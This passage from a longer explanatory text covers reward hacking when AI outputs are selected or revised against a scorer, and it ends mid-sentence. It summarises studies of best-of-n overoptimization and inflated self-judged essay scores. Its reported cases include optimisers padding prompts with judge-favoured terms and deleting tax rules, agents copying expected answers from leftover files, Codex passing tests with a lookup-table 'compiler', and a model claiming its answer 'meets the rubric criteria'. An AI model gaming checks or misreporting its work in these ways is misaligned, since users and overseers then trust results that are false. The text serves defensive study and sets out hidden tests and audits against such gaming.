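where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of right answers, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those of wrong answers. Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average and wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1. If right answers have a standard deviation of 0.7, the crossover comes near 260 drafts. If it is 0.6, the crossover comes near 23. The formula gives only the approximate scale at which trouble starts, but it shows how hard it is to guess a safe number of drafts.

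### The first careful measurement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the decline systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their scorers were reward models, which are language models trained to give higher numbers to outputs that people would prefer. Measuring true quality with human judges would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled the better output in each pair, and they trained smaller scorers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then had a small scorer pick the best of n drafts and checked the gold model's score for the winner.

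They plotted the results against KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a draft that the loop returns, one asks how many times likelier the loop is to return it than the model is to write it in a single attempt. KL divergence is the logarithm of that ratio, averaged over the drafts the loop returns. In best-of-n, the ratio for a draft at position u is n uⁿ⁻¹, and the average works out to

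KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

using natural logarithms. This is 0 for one draft, 0.64 for four and about 10 for 60,000. Ties between scores can only make it smaller, which is why Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the formula as an upper bound.

Let d be the square root of KL, and let R be the gold score of the returned draft, measured from the average draft in standard deviations. Gao and colleagues found that the results followed the curve

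R = d(a − bd).

In the formula, a sets how steeply quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly the scorer's errors reduce it. The formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted new results well when tested with n up to 60,000.

As an illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Drafts | KL | d | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
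| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, or about 147 drafts, where it equals a²/(4b) = 1. The curve is very flat around the peak, so 16 drafts give 90% of the maximum gain, and 60,000 still give about two-thirds of it.

If the scorer is worse and b doubles to 0.5, the peak is half as high and comes at about six drafts. The gain is gone by 147 drafts, and at 60,000 the returned draft is 1.8 standard deviations worse than an average one. A developer who doesn't know b is safer using a small number of drafts, because that gives up little if the scorer is good and avoids a lot of harm if it isn't.

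In the experiments, larger scorers had smaller values of b. More training data generally helped too, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger drafting model wrote better drafts and gained less from selection. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller model's, so using a larger drafting model did not allow much more selection before the output got worse.

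Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise can't explain the decline. They think the main cause is that the scorers learned from ordinary outputs, while heavy selection turns up unusual ones. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a scorer may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where extra length helps.

The gold model was itself a language model, so its mistakes counted as true quality. Human judges might have found that quality peaked earlier. The models are also old and the tasks were general instructions, so the fitted values of a and b shouldn't be applied to a current system.

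### Decline is one of four possible curves

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) ask what shapes the quality curve can take. Their theorem covers selection methods whose strength depends on one number, such as n. It assumes that:

- no two drafts have the same score, so the scores can be replaced by positions in the ranking
- for any two strengths, the stronger method favours a draft over the weaker method by a ratio that rises with the draft's score
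- true quality stays within fixed limits.

Best-of-n satisfies the second assumption because the ratio between n₂ and n₁ drafts is (n₂/n₁) × u^(n₂ − n₁), which rises with u when n₂ is larger than n₁.

By the theorem, average true quality then rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once as selection increases. Which of these happens depends on whether quality rises or falls with the score at each end of the ranking.

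| As selection gets stronger, quality… | Among the lowest-scored drafts, a higher score means… | Among the highest-scored drafts, a higher score means… |
|---|---|---|
| keeps improving | better or equal quality | better or equal quality |
| rises, then falls (reward hacking) | better quality | worse quality |
| falls, then rises ("reward grokking") | worse quality | better quality |
| keeps falling | worse or equal quality | worse or equal quality |

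Khalaf and colleagues call this theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but hacking is inevitable only in the second row, where the scorer is useful at the bottom of the ranking and misleading at the top, and only if the loop keeps adding drafts. An imperfect scorer doesn't have to produce a decline.

The theorem is also too broad, because it allows any bounded measure of quality. Suppose one research summary in 10,000 is outstanding, with a score of 99 and a quality of 100. The average quality of the selected summary would then turn twice, peaking at about 70 with ten drafts, dropping to about 15 with 400, and climbing to nearly 100 with 100,000. The result of Gui and colleagues includes the missing condition that Q itself must turn at most once.

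Khalaf and colleagues saw true quality rise and then fall with more selection in experiments with small reward models trained on a larger one's preferences, including some trained with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. They also propose HedgeTune, a method for finding the peak that needs some measurements of true quality.

The decline was uncommon when Gui and colleagues tested more capable scorers. They tried 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the answers with scores in the top eighth were no worse than average. The six exceptions were all on one set of Python problems.

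Only one of those six, Eurus-RM-7B, clearly followed the rise-and-fall pattern. It did best with two drafts and had lost 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three others made accuracy worse from the second draft onwards, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of these was Nemotron-340B, by far the largest of the three, so even a large reward model can make accuracy worse. Programming is also where tests can most easily replace a reward model.

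These results are reassuring for loops with up to 32 drafts, but they can't rule out rarer faults that would appear with hundreds. A scorer's behaviour can also change with its prompt. On competition mathematics, accuracy showed no clear decline over 256 answers when the reward model Tulu-3 8B was given each question and answer together. When it was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at four drafts and then fell by 6.0 points. Hiding the question while keeping the usual prompt layout caused no clear decline, so the changed layout may have caused the drop. A developer who changes a judge's prompt should therefore treat the judge as a new scorer.

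### How much the scorer's training data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but found no neat formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If people or a gold model have compared M pairs of outputs, and K is the limit on KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

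√min(log M, K).

The loop can be limited by the number of drafts or by the information available about which drafts are good. Choosing from more drafts helps while K is smaller than log M. Once log M is smaller, the limit is the scorer's training data.

The reasoning starts from a simplified model in which each possible output has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and only a share p of these are suitable answers to a given prompt. Nothing in the data helps to distinguish between the other outputs. The most anyone can do is find the best of about 2pM candidates, and the best of m normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Combined with a similar limit from KL, this gives

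gain ≤ σ√(2 min[K, log(1 + 2pM)]).

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by repeating Gao's design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences, and the scorers had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each scorer, they tried up to 8,192 drafts on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score.

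With the smallest scorer and noiseless labels, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the data for that scorer don't establish that the square root is needed. The evidence for it was stronger with the two larger scorers. The experiment added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so it can't separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied ones.

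Each tenfold increase in the scorer's training data raises the peak by slightly less than the one before. More data lets a loop use more drafts, but a very large search isn't justified with a scorer trained on a small set of preferences.

The formula gives the height of the peak in quality but doesn't describe the fall beyond it. The theoretical model has no fall, because its ideal scorer gives each output the average quality that the data imply, so an output unlike those in the data is rated as average. The trained scorers that cause a fall give some of these unfamiliar outputs very high scores.

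### Average quality or win rate

Whether selection has gone too far can depend on the measure of quality. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the win rate, the chance that the returned draft is better than a single fresh draft, with a tie counting as half a win. They argue that this suits tasks such as conversation and creative writing, where people can say which of two outputs they prefer but can't give either a meaningful score.

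They measure the scorer's mistakes in the same way, by how often it ranks two typical drafts in the wrong order. If such mistakes are rare and the model writes good drafts often enough, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that selects from sampled and scored drafts. An earlier analysis that Block co-wrote measured average quality instead, assumed that the scores were close to the true values, and found best-of-n inferior to a more complicated method. For tasks with only right and wrong answers, the two measures agree, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal on both.

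The result depends on choosing n well. In the research summaries, the judge misorders only about 2% of random pairs of drafts, but the win rate still falls to 7% with 256 drafts, after rising from 50% with one to 77% with 11. Sriraman and Block also describe a modified version of best-of-n that avoids such a decline.

The win rate doesn't reflect how bad a loss is. Suppose an invented statistic does so much damage that the true quality of a draft containing one should count as −1,000. The win rates stay the same, so 11 drafts still look best, but average quality falls from 45.5 with one draft to 39.8 with two, and keeps falling as drafts are added. A developer choosing between versions of a friendly reply can reasonably use the win rate. For medical advice, or an agent that can delete files, the average or the rate of serious failures is a better guide.

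### What carries over to revision chains

All these results assume that the drafts are independent and come from one fixed distribution. A revision chain breaks that assumption because each revision depends on the drafts before it. Wahi therefore distinguishes best-of-n, which favours high-scoring outputs from a fixed generator, from repeated revision against a fixed scorer, which can change what the system produces.

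Best-of-n can return any kind of draft at most n times as often as the model writes it. If 1% of summaries contain an invented statistic, the best of four can contain one at most 4% of the time, however much the judge overrates such summaries.

A chain of four drafts has no such limit. Suppose the judge's critiques ask for stronger evidence, and 20% of revisions respond by inventing a statistic. The chance that at least one draft in the chain contains one is

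1 − 0.99 × 0.80³ ≈ 49%.

The judge would then pick that draft. Best-of-n would need 68 fresh drafts to return an invented statistic as often. The KL divergence of this chain's output from a single first draft is at least 1.58, while the best-of-n formula gives 0.64 for four drafts. Using a best-of-n curve to decide how many drafts are safe in a chain could therefore be badly misleading.

Gao and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained the drafting model with reinforcement learning. Each training step started from the model the previous step produced, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning is only an analogy for revision, which changes the text in the context window and not the model, but both build on their own earlier results.

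A large KL isn't necessarily bad. If few first drafts of the meetings function sort the list, and nearly all revisions do so after a failed test, the output has changed a lot for the better. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods, and their reinforcement learning runs reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n despite using much more KL. Selecting from a chain of revisions can also be less risky than selecting from independent drafts. If every revision is nearly the same as the first draft, there are few chances to select an overrated one.

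Some of the theory still applies if a developer runs 16 separate chains in the same way and picks one of the 16 final drafts. Those drafts are independent of each other, so the KL formula holds with n = 16. However, it measures the distance from a typical final draft rather than a typical first draft, so it leaves out the effect of revisions within each chain.

As with any set of drafts, choosing among revisions becomes harmful when the highest-scored ones are worse than those just below them. But Q has to be measured on revisions, because a judge that ranks first drafts well may misjudge drafts written in response to its own comments. Gao and colleagues expected their curves to stop holding if models became able to manipulate a scorer deliberately, which the models they tested were too weak to do.

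## How revision loops come to please the scorer

Best-of-n can pick a draft that the scorer overrated. A revision loop can also lead the author to write more drafts like it, because the author reads the scorer's comments before each revision.

Suppose a judge comments that a report needs to justify its choice of method. The model revising the report could work out why the method suits the data, or it could add a sentence calling the method appropriate and widely used. The second response takes less work and raises the score just as much if the judge can't tell the two apart. This can happen without any change to the model's weights or any intention to deceive, because a comment in the context window makes text that answers it more likely, whether or not the answer has substance.

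In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave models tasks designed so that only cheating earned a high score. Models that reflected on their scores and tried again found shortcuts they rarely or never took in single attempts.

### The essay experiment

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in an ordinary writing task. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One model acted as both judge and author. As the judge, it scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. As the author, it used the scores and comments to rewrite the essay. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, counting the original.

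The researchers independently varied whether the author and the judge saw one or three previous rounds, which made four settings. They ran all 23 essays through each setting, producing 92 chains for GPT-3.5 and another 92 for GPT-4.

The researchers hired 23 people with a humanities background to estimate true quality. Three of them rated each essay using the judge's rubric. Nobody rated two essays from the same chain, so no rater could give an essay credit for improving on the last one. The researchers also had the same model as the judge score each essay without seeing the history or influencing later drafts. They call this the offline judge.

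With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed and stayed high, while the human scores stalled and fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other three qualities, the human scores levelled off after one round or dropped in the last few.

GPT-4 showed less of this. Its scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds.

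The history each role saw made a large difference with GPT-3.5.

| Rounds the author saw | Rounds the judge saw | Gap between the judge in the loop and people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | clear |
| 3 | 3 | larger |
| 1 | 3 | not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | not statistically significant |

### What inflated the scores

Pan, He and colleagues suggest that an author and a judge built on the same model share errors about what makes an essay good, so revision drifts towards essays that exploit those errors. The offline judge is evidence against this as the main cause, because it was also GPT-3.5 and the essays alone didn't push its scores far from the human ones.

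Their other explanation, the shared history, fits better. If a judge can see that it asked for more vivid detail and that the next draft has more detail, it may raise the score because the author complied, even if the essay reads no better.

The scores were clearly inflated only when the judge and the author saw the same amount of history. Seeing three rounds didn't clearly inflate the judge's scores when the author saw a different amount, so sharing context mattered more than its length. The experiment doesn't explain why, and with 23 essays per setting, a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. It is safer to conclude that the judge's scores became inflated inside the conversation, and that the same model was much more accurate when it read each essay fresh.

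Repeated rewriting can damage an essay whatever score the judge gives it, so inflated scores don't explain why the essays got worse. Because the scores were inflated, nothing in the loop revealed the damage.

### Evidence from newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current models and human raters. The nearest test is Alexander (2026), *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each wrote data science projects and revised them twice. Each model also graded all seven models' work, including its own, against a 26-item rubric. The grader received the submission, the rubric and a report on whether the code ran, so it was more like the offline judge than the judge in the conversation.

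The average score rose from 59% to 76%. When all the models except the writer graded the final submissions, the average was 73%, compared with 65% for projects the writer had revised twice without feedback. Most of those graders had taken no part in the loop, so this is some evidence that the feedback improved the work. Opus 5.5, the strongest writer, gained almost nothing from feedback, scoring 94% with it and 93% without.

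On average, models scored their own final submissions about 9 points higher than the other models did, but the gap varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own work 37 points higher and Gemini 3.8 Flash 23 points higher, while Opus 5.5 scored its own 7 points lower. Alexander points out that models that scored themselves generously also tended to score everyone generously, so the 9-point gap doesn't measure favouritism alone.

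Model graders can also agree with each other and be wrong. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well. Only one, replacing real data with simulated data, lowered the grades substantially.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a more extreme case by training a small Qwen model on its own verdicts. The model answered school arithmetic questions without writing out its working, judged the answers, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the wrong answers, and a panel that required all three families to agree still accepted 55% of them. Training changes a model far more than a few rounds of comments do, but the result shows that wrong answers optimized for one judge can also be accepted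 by others.

Human experts are a better check. In *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol revised patent drafts for four rounds using reports from a model judge. On a low reasoning setting, the drafts' average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10, compared with 6.33 without the reports.

A patent attorney scored 22 drafts on the same scales. The judge's scores were 1.85 points higher on average, though the two broadly agreed on which drafts were better overall. Their scores correlated at 0.83 for the figures but only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects. The claims may have differed little in strength, since the judge and the attorney each gave them nearly the same score across drafts. Koike-Akino and colleagues don't report the attorney's scores by round, so it's unclear how much of the rise an attorney would have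 noticed.

### When the target improves and something else gets worse

A separate 2024 study by Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt found a different failure. According to Pan, He and colleagues, a model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement, and both engagement and toxicity rose. The study used simulated readers instead of people.

In the essay experiment, the scorer was wrong about the quality it was supposed to measure, so a more accurate scorer would have helped. In the tweet experiment, the target did improve, but toxicity, which was not part of the target, got worse. To prevent that, someone would have had to notice that toxicity mattered and measure it too. The second draft of the meetings function had the same problem as the tweets if it returned the right answer but reordered the developer's own list.

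### Loops that revise a prompt

Developers also use revision loops to improve an agent's prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops in production, mostly on contracts and compliance documents. One model, the optimiser, proposes a change to the prompt. Software then runs the agent on test cases and keeps the new prompt if the pass rate hasn't fallen.

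In one of these loops, the agent flagged faulty clauses and explained what was wrong with them, and a model judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge weighted certain standard terms heavily. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with fixed text full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change.

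Most of the compliance test sets had fewer than 20 cases, so the exact size of the jump is uncertain. Unchanged precision doesn't prove that the explanations were no better. The change itself is more convincing evidence, because it added vocabulary but no reasoning.

The optimiser could find which words the judge rewarded without being told, because the loop kept changes that scored well. The loop also returned rejected proposals with the reasons for rejection, for up to three attempts, and showed the optimiser all earlier objections each time. Wahi warns that such retries can converge on what satisfies the grader instead of what the task requires.

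The optimisers also followed errors that had nothing to do with a judge's taste in words:

- A data-import bug marked an agreement as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, and the loop counted this as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.
- In a loop meant to improve a judge of code quality, the optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings, and the software filled in 3 out of 5 every time. Since 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop kept the broken prompt.

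In another evaluation, the agents under test copied the expected answers from files left over from earlier runs. They passed all 47 contract cases, whereas agents given the same instructions in a clean environment passed 68.1%. The perfect score revealed the copying, because one faulty case could be passed only by calling an ordinary full stop a fatal violation.

Random scoring errors matter less when a loop revises a reusable prompt than when it revises one answer, because a prompt's score is an average over many cases. Averaging doesn't remove consistent errors, such as extra credit for certain words, so successive revisions can keep raising the score by exploiting them.

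A misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, whereas a misleading explanation may spoil one, as Wahi notes in the framework paper on reward hacking. However, a developer can read the prompt, compare versions and restore an old one. Reading it doesn't always show how the agent will behave, since a one-line change can alter that behaviour a great deal.

### Code that fits the visible tests

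Flattering language can't change a test result, but a program can still fit the tests too closely. An extreme version of the meetings function would store the ten test inputs with their expected outputs and look up the answer. It would pass every test but fail on almost any other list. More often, the reviser fixes only the case that failed a test and leaves a wider fault unfixed.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 449 bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a repair and, separately, a test based on the report. If the repair failed the test, the loop revised the repair, or occasionally the test, up to 15 times. The final repair counted as working if it passed hidden tests from the project's developers.

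One bug report said that Django, a toolkit for building websites, was displaying stored data in Python's format, with single quotes, instead of the standard JSON format, with double quotes. The generated test checked one simple record. The revised repair converted records to JSON and showed a placeholder for an empty value if the conversion failed. It passed this test but failed a hidden one, which used a record that JSON can't represent and required Django to display it in Python's format.

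Of the 220 repairs that initially failed their generated tests, 22 passed them after revision, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests. One of the other eight was already correct before revision, and revision also broke two correct repairs. The net gain was therefore five correct repairs, compared with 22 by the generated tests.

Repairs that passed the generated test without revision were more reliable, with 50 of 229 (21.8%) failing the hidden tests. This comparison probably exaggerates the harm from revision, because the reports that reached the loop may have been harder or had worse tests. When the model couldn't see the generated test and learned only whether its repair had passed, fewer repairs passed, and most of those that did still failed the hidden tests.

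Newer agents have similar trouble. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents added features to programs in stages and usually stopped when their own tests passed. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents tried to improve other agents. The versions they selected gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on hidden ones. On one set of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used keywords to route requests to instructions written for the visible categories, which gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

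More rounds of revision can't fix a fault that no visible test exposes. In an example from *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), all 55 first drafts passed the visible tests, so the loop revised none of them, although five failed the hidden tests.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent keeps revising a much larger program. Their 30 tasks range from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features in ways the specification requires. The agents, which included Codex with GPT-5.2 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6, came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely.

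More searching didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and the largest gaps often grew. The typical gap stayed flatter over time when the search kept the best-scoring version so far, but with Codex this rule produced the largest gap of the three search methods.

The most striking case was a C compiler, which turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

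Such deliberate shortcuts were rare. More typically, a database program handled each kind of query separately but couldn't combine them, so it passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking. That seems too broad, since an incomplete program written in good faith can also pass simple tests and fail harder ones. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler.

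### Formal statements that satisfy the proof assistant

Autoformalization translates an argument from ordinary language into a formal language that software called a proof assistant can check. The proof assistant can confirm that the translation is well formed and that its conclusion follows, but it doesn't check whether the translation means the same as the original, so a reviser can pass the check by changing the meaning.

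Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, built a loop that combined the proof assistant with four model judges, which looked for errors such as changed meanings and missing claims. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the drafts and up to five revisions. The loop kept a revision if it passed every check. It also kept any revision that improved the proof assistant's verdict, even if the judges objected. If the verdict stayed the same, the revision had to resolve one of the judges' objections without raising a new one.

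Xu and colleagues use these rules to work out how a statement with the right meaning can become wrong. For any one round,

chance of losing a right meaning ≤ r × (u + s + b).

Here r is the share of problems in which a version with the right meaning is still under revision. This can happen because a judge wrongly rejected it, or because the proof assistant found a fault in its form. The other three terms are chances that a revision of such a version goes wrong in a particular way:

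- u: it changes the meaning in a way that no judge checks
- s: it changes the meaning, and the judges that should notice raise no new objection
- b: it changes the meaning, and the loop keeps it because the proof assistant's verdict improved.

Revision still did more good than harm. On a sample of everyday reasoning problems, human annotators judged 44% of the first drafts and 52% of the final versions correct. The loop turned a wrong draft into a correct one on 16% of the problems and did the reverse on 8%. On two sets of mathematical statements, it corrected 8% and 16% of the annotated problems and made no correct draft wrong.

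A model judge outside the loop found 13 cases across the full sets in which revision lost a correct meaning. The loop kept the revision in three of the five mathematical cases because the proof assistant's verdict had improved, even though its own judges had flagged new errors in two of them. Those judges raised no new objection in the other ten cases. In one everyday problem, the reviser added the plausible premise that someone was human, which was not in the source. The true number may be higher, because the outside judge missed 72% of the wrong meanings on one mathematical set.

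Every new error in meaning that the statement-checking judge found in the kept revisions came from an attempt to fix something else, such as the syntax or a gap in the inference. These errors are easy to miss if a loop reports only a total score, because a successful repair can raise the total even when it changes the meaning of a sentence that was right.

### Signs a user can see

The clearest sign that a revision loop is pleasing the scorer is a score that keeps rising while an independent measure stays flat. A rise on one task is weak evidence, because graders are noisy. In Alexander's study, about half the third-round score changes were smaller than the differences between repeated grades of the same submission. A gap between the score and the independent measure that widens from round to round across many tasks is much stronger evidence.

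The independent measure should also be a different kind of grader from the judge in the loop. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) used an answer key and a program that checks stated rules to grade revisions made for a judge. A second judge that shared the first one's errors would have counted those errors as improvement.

Growing length is an easier sign to spot but a less reliable one. In Alexander's study, the typical paper grew from about 3,600 words to 4,300 over three rounds. Some of that growth may have been useful, since the rubric asks for particular sections. A loop can also please its scorer without padding. The wrong answers that fooled Zhou's judge became shorter with training. Extra length is a reason to check what the new passages contribute.

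Repeating the judge's wording is a more specific sign that a revision is pleasing the scorer. If the rubric lists "robust methodology" and the next draft describes its methodology as robust, the reader has learned nothing about the method. A user can check for this by deleting the sentences that repeat the judge's terms and seeing whether any information is lost. Deleting the fixed opening in Wahi's compliance loop would have removed no information.

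An author can also claim that the work is correct instead of doing it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found many such claims after training a small model with a rubric-based judge. Asked to derive a physics formula, the model described a derivation and added that "the response meets the rubric criteria", and the judge gave it full marks. A search for similar phrases flagged 75.2% of that model's responses. When the same judge regraded the responses with instructions to give such claims no credit, the average score over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Another training method produced such phrases in only 1.7% of responses, so scoring with a rubric doesn't make them inevitable.

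Alexander's study includes a milder case from a revision loop. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in a paper that the paper's author had checked all the results, although no human author had taken part.

In code, signs that a revision was made to please the scorer include expected outputs copied into the program, special cases for the inputs that appear in the tests, and parts that nothing uses. *Building to the Test* (2026) asked agents to write a software library and gave them the tests. Some put the tested behaviour in a throwaway demonstration program, while the library was missing or unused. The tests passed, but a developer who tried to use the library would have noticed the problem at once.

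## Keeping the scorer honest and knowing when to stop

A developer can catch most of these problems by withholding some evidence, such as a set of tests, from the revision loop. The developer has to set it aside before the first run, because tests the reviser has already seen can't provide an independent check.

### Setting up the loop

For the meetings function, the setup could look like this:

1. The developer writes fifteen tests, gives ten to the loop and hides five. One hidden test checks that the function leaves the original list in order.
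2. The software saves every draft, including the first, with its critique, its score and the tokens it used.
3. One model writes the critiques. The final choice depends on something else, such as the tests or a judge from another model family that sees only the request and the finished drafts.
4. The first draft stays a candidate to the end, and a revision replaces it only by scoring clearly higher.
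5. After the loop has chosen a draft, the software runs the hidden tests on it once.

Saving drafts and keeping the first one add almost no overhead. A separate judge adds a call per draft, and the essay experiment showed that a fresh context matters as much as a different model. Hiding tests gives the reviser less feedback. If the chosen draft fails a hidden test and the developer fixes it in response, that test can't serve as independent evidence again.

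A loop that revises a shared prompt needs stricter separation of roles. In Wahi's system, one model diagnoses failures, a second writes a change and a third reviews it, but none of them can apply it. A coordinating agent first runs fixed checks, such as whether the new prompt still produces readable output, and the reviewing model can't overrule a failed check.

Over about fifty rounds, these safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of the 13 had passed the model's review and then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reading a change is therefore a poor substitute for running it. But running it uses far more tokens, so it makes sense to do the checks that use few tokens first. In one round with 100 cases, diagnosing, writing and reviewing the change took about 15,000 tokens, and running the cases took about 45 million.

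Wahi also hides some cases from the models and records only the overall pass rate on them. On the largest set, the visible cases improved by 11.1 points and the 19 hidden ones by 10.5, which suggests a real improvement. Most of the other sets had only four to eight hidden cases, too few to detect anything except a collapse. Even an overall pass rate reveals information about the hidden cases if the developer uses it often. A developer who tries thirty versions and keeps the one with the best hidden score has selected on that score, so the winner's curse applies again.

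Another guard is a test that no correct answer can pass. For example, a test could wrongly expect a single meeting from 9 to 10 to come back as 9–11. A function that passes has almost certainly had access to the expected answers. This requires one extra test, which has to stay hidden so that the reviser doesn't try to satisfy it.

A model judge should also write its reasons before its score. Wahi found that this order raised a judge's exact agreement with reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%, after four attempts to improve the scoring instructions had failed. The judge matched the reference scores on only five more of the 54 code collections, and a model had supplied most of those scores, but the change takes almost no extra work.

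### Finding the part at fault

To audit the loop, the developer needs tasks with known answers that were not used to build it. The developer grades the first draft, the last draft, the draft the scorer rated highest, and a set of fresh drafts generated with the same amount of compute as the loop. The best draft according to the known answers is the one a perfect scorer could have returned. Counting what happened at each step shows where the loop loses accuracy.

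The numbers below are invented. Three loops each start with 200 first drafts, of which 120 are correct. Each loop critiques and revises every draft once and returns whichever version scores higher. The fresh-draft comparison uses the same budget to write three independent drafts, and the loop's own scorer chooses one.

| Invented results | Loop A | Loop B | Loop C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft right | 60% | 60% | 60% |
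| Last draft right | 57% | 64% | 78% |
| Best-scored draft right | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Truly best draft right | 66% | 66% | 82% |
| Fresh drafts at equal cost, right | 71% | 71% | 61% |
| Wrong drafts in which the critic found the real fault | 16 of 80 | 64 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Faults repaired, of those found | 12 of 16 | 12 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Right drafts broken | 18 of 120 | 4 of 120 | 8 of 120 |

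All three loops raise accuracy from 60% to 65%, so a before-and-after comparison can't tell them apart.

Loop A needs a better critic, because the current one finds only a fifth of the faults. The reviser repairs most of the faults the critic reports. If the critiques of the 18 broken drafts turn out to be false alarms, the critic caused that damage too. Most of the damage doesn't show in the final output because the scorer selects the first draft instead.

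In Loop B, the critic finds most faults, but the reviser repairs few of them. The developer can confirm this by writing correct critiques for twenty of the failures. If the reviser still can't fix them, a better critic won't help, and the next step is to try a stronger reviser or show the current one less of the old draft.

Loop C has a bad scorer. Using it gives a worse result than choosing between the two drafts at random, which would give 69%, or always returning the last one, which would give 78%.

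Loops A and B also lose to fresh drafts, so neither is worth running until someone fixes it. Loop C would beat fresh drafts easily if it just returned its last draft.

The tasks whose result changed are the best guide to whether an improvement is real. Suppose Loop A returns a correct draft on 12 tasks where the first draft was wrong, and a wrong draft on 2 tasks where the first was right. If the loop made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. A five-point gain from correcting 40 drafts and spoiling 30 would be much weaker evidence.

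This audit needs 1,000 grades per loop because each task requires two grades for the loop's drafts and three for the fresh drafts. Grading with an answer key takes little time, but a person who took ten minutes per draft would need about 167 hours, so an audit with human graders has to use fewer tasks or fewer comparisons.

### Relying less on the highest score

The best remedy for a bad scorer is a better one, but when none is available, the loop can use the existing scorer more cautiously. The earlier research summaries are a useful example, since 1% of them contain an invented statistic that earns the highest score.

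HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the number of drafts at which true quality peaks. It needs a set of drafts with both the scorer's numbers and measurements of true quality. It replaces each score with its position u in the ranking, from 0 to 1, and finds the n that solves

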